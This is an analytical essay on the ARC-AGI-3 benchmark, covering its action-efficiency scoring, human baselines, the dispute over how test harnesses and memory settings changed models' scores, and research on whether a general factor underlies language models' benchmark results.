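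Players also find the games more familiar than the designers might hope. Liu and colleagues found analogies to things outside the game in 37 of 144 completed human playthroughs and in 26 of 119 successful runs by AI systems. One AI system compared the game lf52 to peg solitaire, and another compared ft09 to Lights Out, an electronic puzzle. Such analogies can mislead. One player of bp35 mistook an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games and had to drop the idea. But analogies still give a player who knows many games somewhere to start.

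The designers used separate checks to stop players from winning by luck. Random search could beat some of the preview games. The winner of a contest on those games used a small network that learned which actions would change the screen, and completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions. For the full benchmark, the designers had programs play at random for up to a million steps and required every level after the tutorial to remain unbeaten. They also mapped the situations a player could reach in a level and estimated the chance that random play would win. The limit was 1 in 10,000, although tutorials can be easier. For example, random play has a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level of ls20.

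The strongest protection against practice is probably the choice of hidden games. The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. The designers made the hidden games harder and gave them rules that overlap little with those of the public games, following the foundation's advice that hidden tasks should differ in kind from public ones. All 135 games still share a screen format, a set of controls and a structure of levels, so a developer could train a model on large numbers of imitation games, a risk the foundation acknowledges.

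### How the score works

ARC Prize calls the score Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For each level, h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the calculation is:

Level score S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Game score = Σ (level number × S) / Σ (level number)

An unfinished level scores zero, and a game's score cannot exceed the finished levels' share of the total weight. The final result is the average of all the game scores.

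Squaring makes wasted actions expensive. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent for the level instead of 50, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Weighting by level number reduces the value of the tutorial, which a player might beat by chance. Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | AI actions | h / a | Level score | Weight × score |
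|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Unfinished | – | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 7.03. Dividing that by the sum of the weights, 15, gives a game score of 46.9 percent. An AI that finishes only the first four levels can score at most 66.7 percent. This one loses 33.3 points for the unfinished level, 15 for the slow third level and 4.8 for the second. Real games are a little longer, averaging about seven levels. *Schema* (2026), a paper on an AI system that plays them, counts 183 levels in the 25 public games.

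*ARC-AGI-3* gives two different maximums for a level score. Its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a score of about 1.32, but its text gives a maximum of 115 percent. The current documentation matches the text because it squares the ratio first and then caps the result at 1.15. If the AI in the example had finished the fourth level in 20 actions, it would have scored 50.9 percent under the documented rule and 55.5 percent under the paper's formula.

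A level score above 1 can make up for a weaker level in the same game. If the AI reached the maximum on the first four levels, it could take 47 actions on the last one, where the human baseline is 40, and still score 100 percent. ARC Prize therefore slightly overstates what a score of 100 percent means when it says that the AI matched or beat the human baseline on every level.

Stopping runs early can also lower scores considerably. To save money, the foundation ends a run once the AI has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The AI then never reaches the later levels, which carry most of the weight. The foundation calls the effect negligible because a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4 percent, but an AI that would have learned slowly at first and then played well could lose far more than that.

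### The human baseline

To choose the games, the foundation invited members of the public to a testing center in San Francisco. It recorded 486 people making 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person could attempt a given game only once, for at most 30 minutes, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The foundation excluded people who rushed through games with little effort.

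About ten people tried each game in the benchmark. The foundation accepted a game only if at least two of them finished every level, and it revised or dropped the rest. The claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games is true because of how the foundation selected them. As with the earlier ARC tests, it is little evidence of how well a typical person does.

The published results for the public games give a better idea of what individuals can do. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten testers finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records of play that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public set. OpenAI was defending its own model's score, so it had an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate is plausible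 given how many people failed to finish. The average is probably lower on the hidden games, which the designers made harder.

An AI that scores 100 percent has therefore done much better than the average tester. The standard is this high because the human baseline ignores people who get stuck. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the one in the middle, or the slower of the middle two. For example, thirteen people tried su15, but only three completed its ninth and last level, so the baseline for that level is the second-lowest number of actions among those three.

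The standard was originally higher. The Decoder, a news site, reported at launch that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize then switched to the median after finding that an unlucky early choice in one level could make the fewest possible actions unreachable, so a very tight baseline partly measured luck. It also raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15, after finding that one weak level could keep a player below 100 percent even if they easily beat the baseline on most levels. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

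### What an action count leaves out

RHAE counts actions but not thinking, so an AI can reason for an hour before each move, or write a simulation of the game and try thousands of moves in it, without adding to its count. In one setup that let GPT-6 Astra run code, ARC Prize observed the model writing separate programs for tu93's maze, combat and patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize warns that such results describe a model together with its tools, and notes that the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

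People also had little reason to save actions, because they were paid for finishing games within a fixed session. If they could learn something by pressing a key, they had no reason to stop and think instead. OpenAI points out that the models aren't told how their play is scored either, but a model that reasons at length before every move will tend to use fewer actions anyway. The human baselines may therefore be higher than the number of actions people would need if they tried to use as few as possible. Paying a group of testers to save actions would show how much difference this makes.

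Computing costs don't count toward the score, although ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots them beside it. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the 55 semi-private games cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize puts the cost of a human attempt at $12.78 before bonuses. It says most of this pays for the person's time, and that electricity equal to the energy the brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent. By either comparison, a model can match the number of actions people take while using far more resources.

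The score doesn't account for what a player learned beforehand, which is its largest omission. To illustrate the problem, the foundation released a program that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying human solutions. The program learns nothing during the game, and it takes few actions because people had already done the exploring. For this reason, the official leaderboard doesn't report scores on the public games. The foundation also says it will focus on general systems not specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3. It can keep the hidden games secret and control the software around a model, but it can't inspect how a commercial model was trained.

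Contest scores can depend partly on preparation. Frieder describes agents that test ideas about a game with short batches of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files. In one entry, the language model also had extra training on recorded attempts by agents of the same kind. Frieder did not train it on the test games, so the agents still had to learn each one, but their action counts leave out the earlier attempts used for training.

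### Action efficiency and Chollet's definition

Unlike earlier ARC scores, RHAE counts the actions a player takes in the game itself, which are part of the experience in Chollet's formula. This is an advance over counting correct grids, because a player who needs few actions to learn an unfamiliar game is making good use of limited evidence, which is close to what Chollet meant by intelligence. But RHAE still leaves out prior knowledge and earlier practice, for both people and machines. For example, the baseline does not account for the experience of an adult who has played video games for 20 years.

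Even within a game, many actions have little to do with learning. Suppose a level takes at least 25 actions for someone who already knows the rules. One new player finishes it in 30 and another in 40. The second player took three times as many extra actions, 15 instead of 5, but only a third more actions in total. The difference in learning may be much larger than the one-third difference in total actions, or the second player may have learned the rules just as quickly and then planned a poor route. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the gap between the shortest playthrough and the best first attempts to exploration and learning the rules, but RHAE uses only the total.

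Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on how much of the total is learning. They found that 47.2 percent of people's actions only pursued a goal, 9.1 percent only gathered information and 28.4 percent did both. After recognizing all the main rules relevant to a level, people took another 95.1 actions on average to complete it, compared with 49.2 for AI systems with supporting software. The AI systems' advantage in action counts may therefore come partly from better planning. The figures are approximate because a language model did most of the classifying, with samples checked by hand, and people don't say everything they notice. The study also covers only completed games, and the researchers told people that detailed commentary mattered more than speed.

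An action count also doesn't show what a player has understood. Liu and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps pushing an object, who could be experimenting, carrying out a plan or repeating a mistake. Their recordings show that people often manage with a rough idea of a rule. Rough descriptions of rules appeared in half of the human playthroughs and in 14.3 percent of the successful AI runs, where precise coordinates and distances were more common. If efficient learning includes knowing which details to ignore, RHAE measures that skill only when it saves actions.

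The designers also wanted to measure planning and goal-setting, so RHAE fits their broader idea of agentic intelligence better than it fits Chollet's original definition. It is best understood as measuring how few actions a system needs to learn and win a short game, given what it already knows. A high score on hidden games is better evidence of learning ability than a high score on familiar puzzles. How much better depends on how different the hidden games are from anything the model practiced on, which outsiders cannot check.

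### The "residual gap"

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the whole series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. The foundation counts a system as AGI if it can learn whatever people can learn, and just as efficiently. The gap changes as AI improves, so the foundation makes a new test when models catch up with the old one. Chollet and colleagues therefore consider it important that ARC tasks remain hard for AI and easy for people.

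Choosing tests this way affects what the scores mean. If people can easily learn 100 kinds of problem and an AI system can learn only 90 of them, a designer looking for a gap will choose one of the other ten. The system's low score on that test is unsurprising and gives no information about the 90 kinds it can learn. If a later system passes, the score shows that one gap has closed, but not whether the developers found a general improvement that also helps with the remaining nine or worked on that one kind of problem until the system could do it.

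A search for tests that AI systems fail can also turn up tests they fail for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. A model may lose a game because it can't work out the rules, or because the software around it discards its notes. Without investigation, either failure looks like a gap between AI and human intelligence.

Still, the designers have a good argument for their method. If AGI means the ability to learn anything a human can, then one skill that people learn easily and an AI system cannot is enough to show that the system is not AGI, even if someone searched for that skill deliberately. ARC Prize used its human study this way in April 2026, writing, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Passing the test cannot prove that a system is AGI, because there may be another such skill that nobody has tested.

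By September, GPT-6 Astra had used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels in one setup, so the benchmark results no longer ruled out AGI under the foundation's definition. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress toward generalization but did not claim the model was AGI. It noted that it had said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and added that, unlike the real world, the games have a narrow format, predictable rules and fixed goals. This position is consistent with the argument from counterexamples. It also means that no score on an ARC test, however high, can establish AGI, and that the foundation needs a new test to show that a gap remains.

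ARC Prize also reported that, contrary to its expectation, leading models tend either to miss a game's rules or to understand them and then play about as efficiently as people. It had thought that AI systems would keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games, which is still true of brute-force programs. If the pattern in leading models holds, counting finished levels alone would rank them in much the same order as RHAE does.

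The time it takes to find and close a gap between what people learn easily and what AI can learn may be more informative than any single score. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years, while a model passed the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 after about six months. This could mean that fewer problems remain that are easy for people but hard for AI, or that developers now prepare for well-known benchmarks much faster. The foundation's founders wrote that future versions would focus on shrinking the gap toward zero (ARC Prize, 2025). If many independent designers searched for tasks that ordinary people learn easily and AI cannot, and found none, that would be stronger evidence of AGI than a perfect score on a test the foundation had already published.

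### Plans for ARC-AGI-4

Liu and colleagues suggest making future games harder based on how players learn. Rules could contradict everyday expectations, so analogies stop helping. Effects could be hidden or delayed, so a player has to gather evidence over many actions. Players could also build devices, such as an automatic sorting system, whose parts are simple but behave unpredictably in combination.

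Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and to test a different ability with it. The benchmark would target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. The organizers argue that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. Case and Danger say the new test is about open-ended innovation. In September ARC Prize was also considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself better at improving itself.

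Invention will be harder to score than a game, because a program can detect when a player has won a level, but judging whether an idea is new and useful usually takes a person or an agreed standard. The human baseline may also be a problem. Ordinary people could finish many of the ARC-AGI-3 games in a few minutes, so an AI system's failure was striking. If ARC-AGI-4 requires ideas that few people would have in a 90-minute session, failing it would no longer show that AI lacks an ability most people have.

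## One model, two scores: the ARC-AGI-3 test-setup dispute

When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games in September 2026, the model's best score was 62.7 percent in one setup and 99.9 percent in another. The setups used the same model but different harnesses, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use during a test.

A harness matters more in a game than in a grid puzzle. A model can solve a grid puzzle in one reply, but a game takes dozens or hundreds, one for each action. Language models don't retain earlier replies on their own, so the harness has to send some record of the game with every request. In 2026, ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed about what that record should contain, a choice that changed one Google model's score by almost 48 points.

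### The rule against harnesses

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, with 0.5 percent on the semi-private games. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.4 percent, GPT-5.4 0.2 percent and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1 percent. The models had no tools, and all four got the same short prompt, which told them to win the game and that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize described this as testing without a harness, although software that passes a model's replies back to it is itself a very simple harness.

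*ARC-AGI-3* says the rule guards against two kinds of overfitting, meaning preparation that raises a score without making the system more capable elsewhere. Task-specific overfitting is preparation for particular games, such as using knowledge of the public games to configure a harness and then testing it on them. Domain-specific overfitting is preparation for this type of game, such as training a model on many imitations or writing suitable strategies into the harness. Hidden games prevent task-specific overfitting but protect much less against the domain-specific kind. The foundation counted even a hand-picked set of tools as outside help, because it did not want to measure "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a specialized system.

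Its evidence came from tests before the launch. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built one that let the model write Python code to search the record of its own actions. This harness raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game tr87 from 0 to 97.1 percent. On bp35, the model scored 0 percent with or without it.

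The foundation concluded, correctly it seems, that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and handle the answer format, since it played tr87 well once it had help. The foundation also concluded that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games, but the example supports this less well. tr87 is not among the three games the researchers worked from, so the harness apparently did help with an unfamiliar game, though not with every one. Most of the people who tried bp35 also failed to finish it.

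### OpenAI's two settings

Scores stayed very low through the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 on the semi-private games. Claude Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize published that result with a new prompt, in which it explicitly invited models to carry context forward, so even the minimal setup changed a little. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent.

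OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's result, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Its researchers looked at the recorded games and found two problems with the harness.

After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Suppose Sol had worked out that a blue switch opens a door and decided to walk left to reach it. On the next turn, it could see that it had moved left and any brief note it had written, but not the reasoning behind the move, so it had to work out the game again before every action.

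The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 screens. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of vc33, so a model that played as efficiently would no longer have the start of the level in its record by the time it reached the end.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and Codex. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarizes the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

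OpenAI had an interest in the result. It also changed both settings together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But the comparison used the same model and the same games, so it is good evidence that the official harness lowered Sol's score. It does not show that the harness was the only problem, since even with both settings on, Sol scored below the 48 percent that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester.

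Sol's official 7.8 percent comes from the semi-private games, which are harder than the games behind its 38.3 percent. Comparing the two scores makes the gain look nearly fivefold, when it was about threefold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the 38.3 percent as beating Opus 5's 30.2 percent. Opus 5's score also comes from the semi-private games, so the two figures don't show which model is better.

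In a reply that The Decoder added to its story, Chollet ruled out any harness that developers had made for the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings if their makers had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them. He admitted that this created "a potential parity issue", since each company has its own settings, but thought it tolerable if testers reported the settings and the cost. This was a change from March, when the foundation had promised the same conditions for every model.

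### The Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses

ARC Prize made the change in September, when it began reporting results from the two harnesses defined in its testing policy. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer built, such as retained reasoning and compaction.

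GPT-6 Astra was the first model with published results from both. ARC Prize tested it at six levels of reasoning effort on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter but a large difference with the Standard harness. Oddly, Astra did twice as well on the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little, which ARC Prize does not explain. One possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. A model that reasons briefly in private would lose that thinking and might leave only a short note in its reply.

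In the bottom row, reasoning was switched off, so there was little private reasoning to retain, yet the Provider Adapter still added more than 60 points. Much of that gain probably came from how it handles long histories. Running the two settings separately would test this.

The higher-scoring harness, the Provider Adapter, also cost less to run. Astra's best Standard run cost $26,098, about $7,300 more than its best Provider Adapter run. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster.

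The next table shows how scores on the semi-private games rose over eight months. The Standard column includes results from the minimal setup ARC Prize used before it introduced the name "Standard".

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
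| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Sources disagree about Fable 5.2's Standard score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives 79 percent, while Faisal, reporting on the organizers' December results, gives 81.2 percent. ARC Prize lists the model at 97.72 percent on its results page without naming the harness. That score almost certainly comes from the Provider Adapter, because it is far above both Standard figures and because the page's score for Gemini 4 Argon matches the Provider Adapter score that Faisal reports for that model. Either Standard figure puts Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

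The Standard column is the better guide to progress. Its harness stayed nearly the same while the best score rose from 0.5 to about 80 percent, so changes in the models must account for most of the rise. The leading models also differ more in their Standard scores than in their Provider Adapter scores, which are all close to the maximum. The differences in Standard scores may partly reflect how well each model takes notes, since Gemini 4 Argon scored 48 points lower without its developer's memory features and Fable 5.2 scored about 17 points lower.

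ARC Prize's results page puts all these figures in one column. Between July and September, the column shows OpenAI's models jumping from 7.78 to 99.95 percent, although the harness changed in between. Many news reports made the same comparison when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later corrected TNW's own coverage and gave the like-for-like figures, 7.8 and 62.7 percent.

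The published figures for Astra also varied. TNW reports that Chollet gave the Standard score as 66 percent in a post, although ARC Prize's table had 62.7 percent. ARC Prize's launch analysis gives the best Provider Adapter score as 99.9 percent, while its results page now has 99.95 percent. OpenAI's draft announcement had 98.6 percent, the score from the maximum-effort run, but the live version had 99.99 percent. The differences among the Provider Adapter figures don't change what the score means, since even the worst of the six runs reached 96.7 percent.

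### How Astra played

Astra's action counts are more surprising than its completion rate. Using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it beat the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and took 51.7 percent fewer actions per level on average. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt called the model a step change in "how efficiently it learns" to solve new environments.

Astra's notes give some evidence of how it did this. In the game s5i5, where the player lengthens and shortens colored parts, it wrote plans such as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`. The first number in each step identifies a color and the second a target length. In another game it wrote `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, meaning that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. ARC Prize found similar notes from other models but thought Astra's were unusually precise and compact.

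Such notes serve the same purpose as think-aloud recordings in studies of human test-takers. They suggest that Astra had worked out the parts of a game and the effect of each control, which is what the designers meant by modeling. The evidence is limited because ARC Prize picked the examples and a model's notes may leave out some of what guided its moves. But a model that was guessing or replaying a memorized solution would have little use for a plan based on how the game works.

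### Harnesses built for the games

Developers outside the official tests have done much more than turn on two settings. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, presents a harness called Schema that leaves the model's weights unchanged. With Schema, the model writes the rules of a game as a program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and plans its moves inside the program.

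GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness, 38.3 percent with OpenAI's two settings and 95.35 percent with the Schema harness. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached 99 percent with Schema.

Part of Schema's advantage comes from reruns, which the human testers did not get. Whenever a game score was below 80, the team reran the game with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score. Still, reruns are unlikely to explain most of the 57-point gap between Schema and OpenAI's settings, so a good procedure seems to have helped Sol a great deal.

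General-purpose products can also raise scores. Strands Agents, which makes a software kit for building AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with its kit, compared with the official 30.16 percent. According to TNW, Opus 5 also cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia. These results suggest that models from before GPT-6 had more of the necessary abilities than their official scores implied, but they don't show that the models could have organized those abilities without help.

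ARC Prize's Kaggle contest openly allows such engineering. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2025 preview contest with 12.58 percent and the 2026 contest with 72.56 percent. No one won the $700,000 grand prize. Frieder's agents scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard with one graphics processor and nine hours of computing. Fox and colleagues won the contest's separate track for papers with a method that lets a model use code to search a complete history of what it saw and did.

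These scores are not comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3 percent on the Standard harness, though the numbers are close. The contest entries played different hidden games and used smaller models, along with software that their teams built for ARC-AGI-3. A high contest score shows that a team can prepare a system to learn new games of a known kind.

Adding parts to a system does not always improve its results. According to ARC Prize, one of the three teams that won the contest's first milestone prize got its best result with all the extra parts of its system turned off. The team also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results, which supports the foundation's decision to keep public-set scores off its official leaderboard.

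### Lost memory and borrowed intelligence

The case for the Provider Adapter rests on the comparison with human testers, who could remember their earlier reasoning from one move to the next. If a model fails because the harness has deleted its plan, the low score reflects what Messick called construct-irrelevant difficulty. ARC Prize's own list of the four abilities it wants to measure supports this objection, because it does not include writing notes to make up for deleted context.

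ARC Prize reasonably responds that a future AGI should be able to succeed with the Standard harness, which gives a model all the information it needs and lets it write down anything. A capable person with severe memory loss might cope by keeping excellent notes. Deciding what to write down also takes some understanding of the game, so note-taking isn't wholly separate from modeling.

That answer justifies using the Standard harness as a demanding test. It is a weaker reason to compare the scores with a human baseline, since the people who set the baseline never faced the same demand. An experiment with relay teams of people could show how much the demand matters. Each person would make one move, write a note and hand the game to someone who knew only the notes and the visible record. If relay teams did far worse than ordinary players, the Standard harness would be measuring something that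 the human baseline leaves out.

The case against purpose-built harnesses goes back to Chollet's view of Deep Blue, whose skill at chess he credited mainly to its engineers. Schema's designers knew the games have exact, predictable rules and supplied a strategy that suits them. A model that follows this strategy deserves credit for finding each game's rules, but the designers chose to have it write the rules as a program and plan inside it. The simulations that Astra wrote when ARC Prize let it run code are better evidence about the model, although the harness still supplied the means to run them.

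People also use tools and learn methods from others, as some defenders of harnesses might reply. This is a good reason to measure models with their tools when assessing what a product can do. But the human testers had no such tools, and nobody had taught them a method for these games.

### A criterion for fair setups

Chollet's rule concerns where a harness came from, but it needs a second condition about the comparison with people. A score is fair evidence of how well a model learns new games if the developers would have built the same harness even if ARC-AGI-3 had never existed, and if the harness leaves the model about as well equipped as the human testers were. The table applies both conditions to the main cases.

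| Harness | Independent of ARC-AGI-3? | Model's position compared with human testers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No, but it contains no advice about the games | Worse, because it loses its private reasoning |
| Provider Adapter | Yes, in its memory features | Similar, perhaps with a more exact memory |
| Duke | No | Better, because it can search an exact record with code |
| Schema | No | Better, because it has a method, simulations and some second attempts |
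| Program that replays human solutions | No | Much better, because it has the answers |

By this criterion, the Provider Adapter scores are the best available evidence about learning, and the Standard scores are more useful for comparing companies' models under shared conditions. The launch scores of under 1 percent probably understated what models could do, but the size of the gap is hard to estimate without Provider Adapter runs for those models. A general agent kit like the one from Strands would meet the first condition if its users added no advice about the games, but not the second if it let the model run code.

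The first condition depends on developers' intentions, which outsiders can't observe. They can instead run the same harness, unchanged, on unrelated tasks. Retained reasoning should help with almost any long task, while a procedure for mapping colored grids should help with very few.

The boundary between harness and model also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would end up inside commercial models, as had already happened with step-by-step reasoning. Researchers first added it through prompts, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. Similarly, a future model might learn in training to write and test a simulation of every new game. It would then do so on the Standard harness without any advice, which would satisfy the criterion.

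Training can therefore overfit a model to a particular domain, and this can affect its score in any harness. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and considers targeted training a plausible reason for the model's record score, though Anthropic has not explained the gain. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 was statistically level with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. If Opus 5 led on ARC-AGI-3 because it had become better at learning new games in general, it should have had some advantage on Witness too.

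## Whether puzzle scores go with scores on other tasks

If a puzzle measures a general ability to learn, systems that do well on it should also tend to do well on very different tasks. AI models' scores on most benchmarks are correlated, and the little evidence that includes ARC-AGI scores shows a similar pattern. But newer and larger models do better at nearly everything, so scores on two benchmarks can be correlated even if the benchmarks measure entirely different abilities.

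### The search for a g factor in language models

Researchers can look for a g factor in AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test. Burnell, Hao and colleagues did this with 29 models and 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. Three factors (comprehension, reasoning, and predicting the next word) explained the scores better than one did. Together they accounted for 82 percent of the variation, and the largest accounted for 33 percent. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning but lower on predicting ordinary text.

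One of the tasks, matching patterns of abstract symbols, resembled a novel puzzle. Scores on it correlated 0.87 with scores on grade-school mathematics, 0.90 with recognizing toxic comments and only 0.41 with questions from a law school admission test. It is odd that the correlation was lower for the law school questions than for toxic comments, since only the law school questions are supposed to test reasoning. The small sample may explain it. Two of the 29 models, both versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, scored 3.6 and 3.1 on the reasoning factor, while no other model scored above 1.04. With two such outliers, any two tasks that both versions did well on will correlate strongly.

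Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The models' scores on 12 tests correlated with each other at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. One general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation in scores, versus 40 to 50 percent in people.

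The difference is partly technical, because many AI tests have hundreds of questions, so luck affects the scores less. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. All 12 tests were also verbal. Ilić and Gignac had expected the tests to fall into four groups from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, but that model gave no interpretable solution. After exploring the data, they settled on a model with the general factor and one smaller factor for reading and knowledge.

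They named the general factor "artificial general ability" because they could not tell whether it reflected intelligence or achievement, meaning what the models had already learned. Their tests could not settle this. None of the three tests meant to measure fluid reasoning used matrix puzzles. Two consisted of mathematics problems, and the third required models to identify the most likely continuation of an everyday scene.

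Ilić and Gignac describe a way to separate general intelligence from skill at the task, which the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed in 2011 after IBM's Watson won the quiz show Jeopardy! Experts on human intelligence would write a new set of tests for the machine. At the first level, developers could supply data and algorithms to suit the tests. At the second, they could add nothing, and only success at this level would count as intelligence. Hidden ARC-AGI puzzles come close to the second level if developers have not trained the machine on imitations of them.

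### Why all the scores rise at once

A general factor across models may not mean the same thing as one across people. Developers train models on overlapping internet text with similar methods, and they use more data and computing power for each generation. They also know which benchmarks people follow and try to raise their models' scores on them.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Four models from 2024 score 20 or 30 on translation and on arithmetic, with one model for each combination. Four models from 2026 score 70 or 80 in the same pattern. Within either year, the correlation between the two skills is zero. Across all eight models it is 0.96, and a single dimension explains 98 percent of the variation. The correlation would be just as high if the developers had improved the two skills through separate work.

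*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* checks for this effect in 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 90 percent of the variation. It still accounted for 77 percent after the score expected from each model's release date was subtracted. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* makes a similar check for model size, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when the analysis controlled for the number of weights.

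So neither release date nor size explains all of the agreement. But both are crude measures of what a developer put into a model. Two models of the same size and age can differ greatly in the quality of their training data, and better data could raise every score without creating any single underlying ability.

The second of these works, an Oxford master's thesis, goes further and argues that the general factor is a stand-in for model size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation that the tasks shared. The thesis's preferred analysis took model size into account and assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve, not a straight line, as ability increases. Its largest factor accounted for only 41 percent, but so did the largest factor in an analysis that used the curve without accounting for model size. The curve therefore seems to explain the drop, and the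 comparison does not show that the general factor is a stand-in for model size.

Correlations among human test scores don't require a single cause either. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* explains, they could come from separate mental processes that overlap or help one another develop. But human g, the general factor in those scores, also predicts education and job performance, so it has practical meaning whatever its cause. A general factor in models' scores would need similar evidence from work outside the benchmarks.

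### Deep and contingent explanations

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one index of general capability. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how well one dimension describes such data. The first component accounted for about half the variation in scores. A second component was only borderline significant. Doing well on tasks such as operating a computer raised a model's score on it, while doing well on vision and very hard mathematics lowered it. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title.

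The article offers two explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work to improve each one because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

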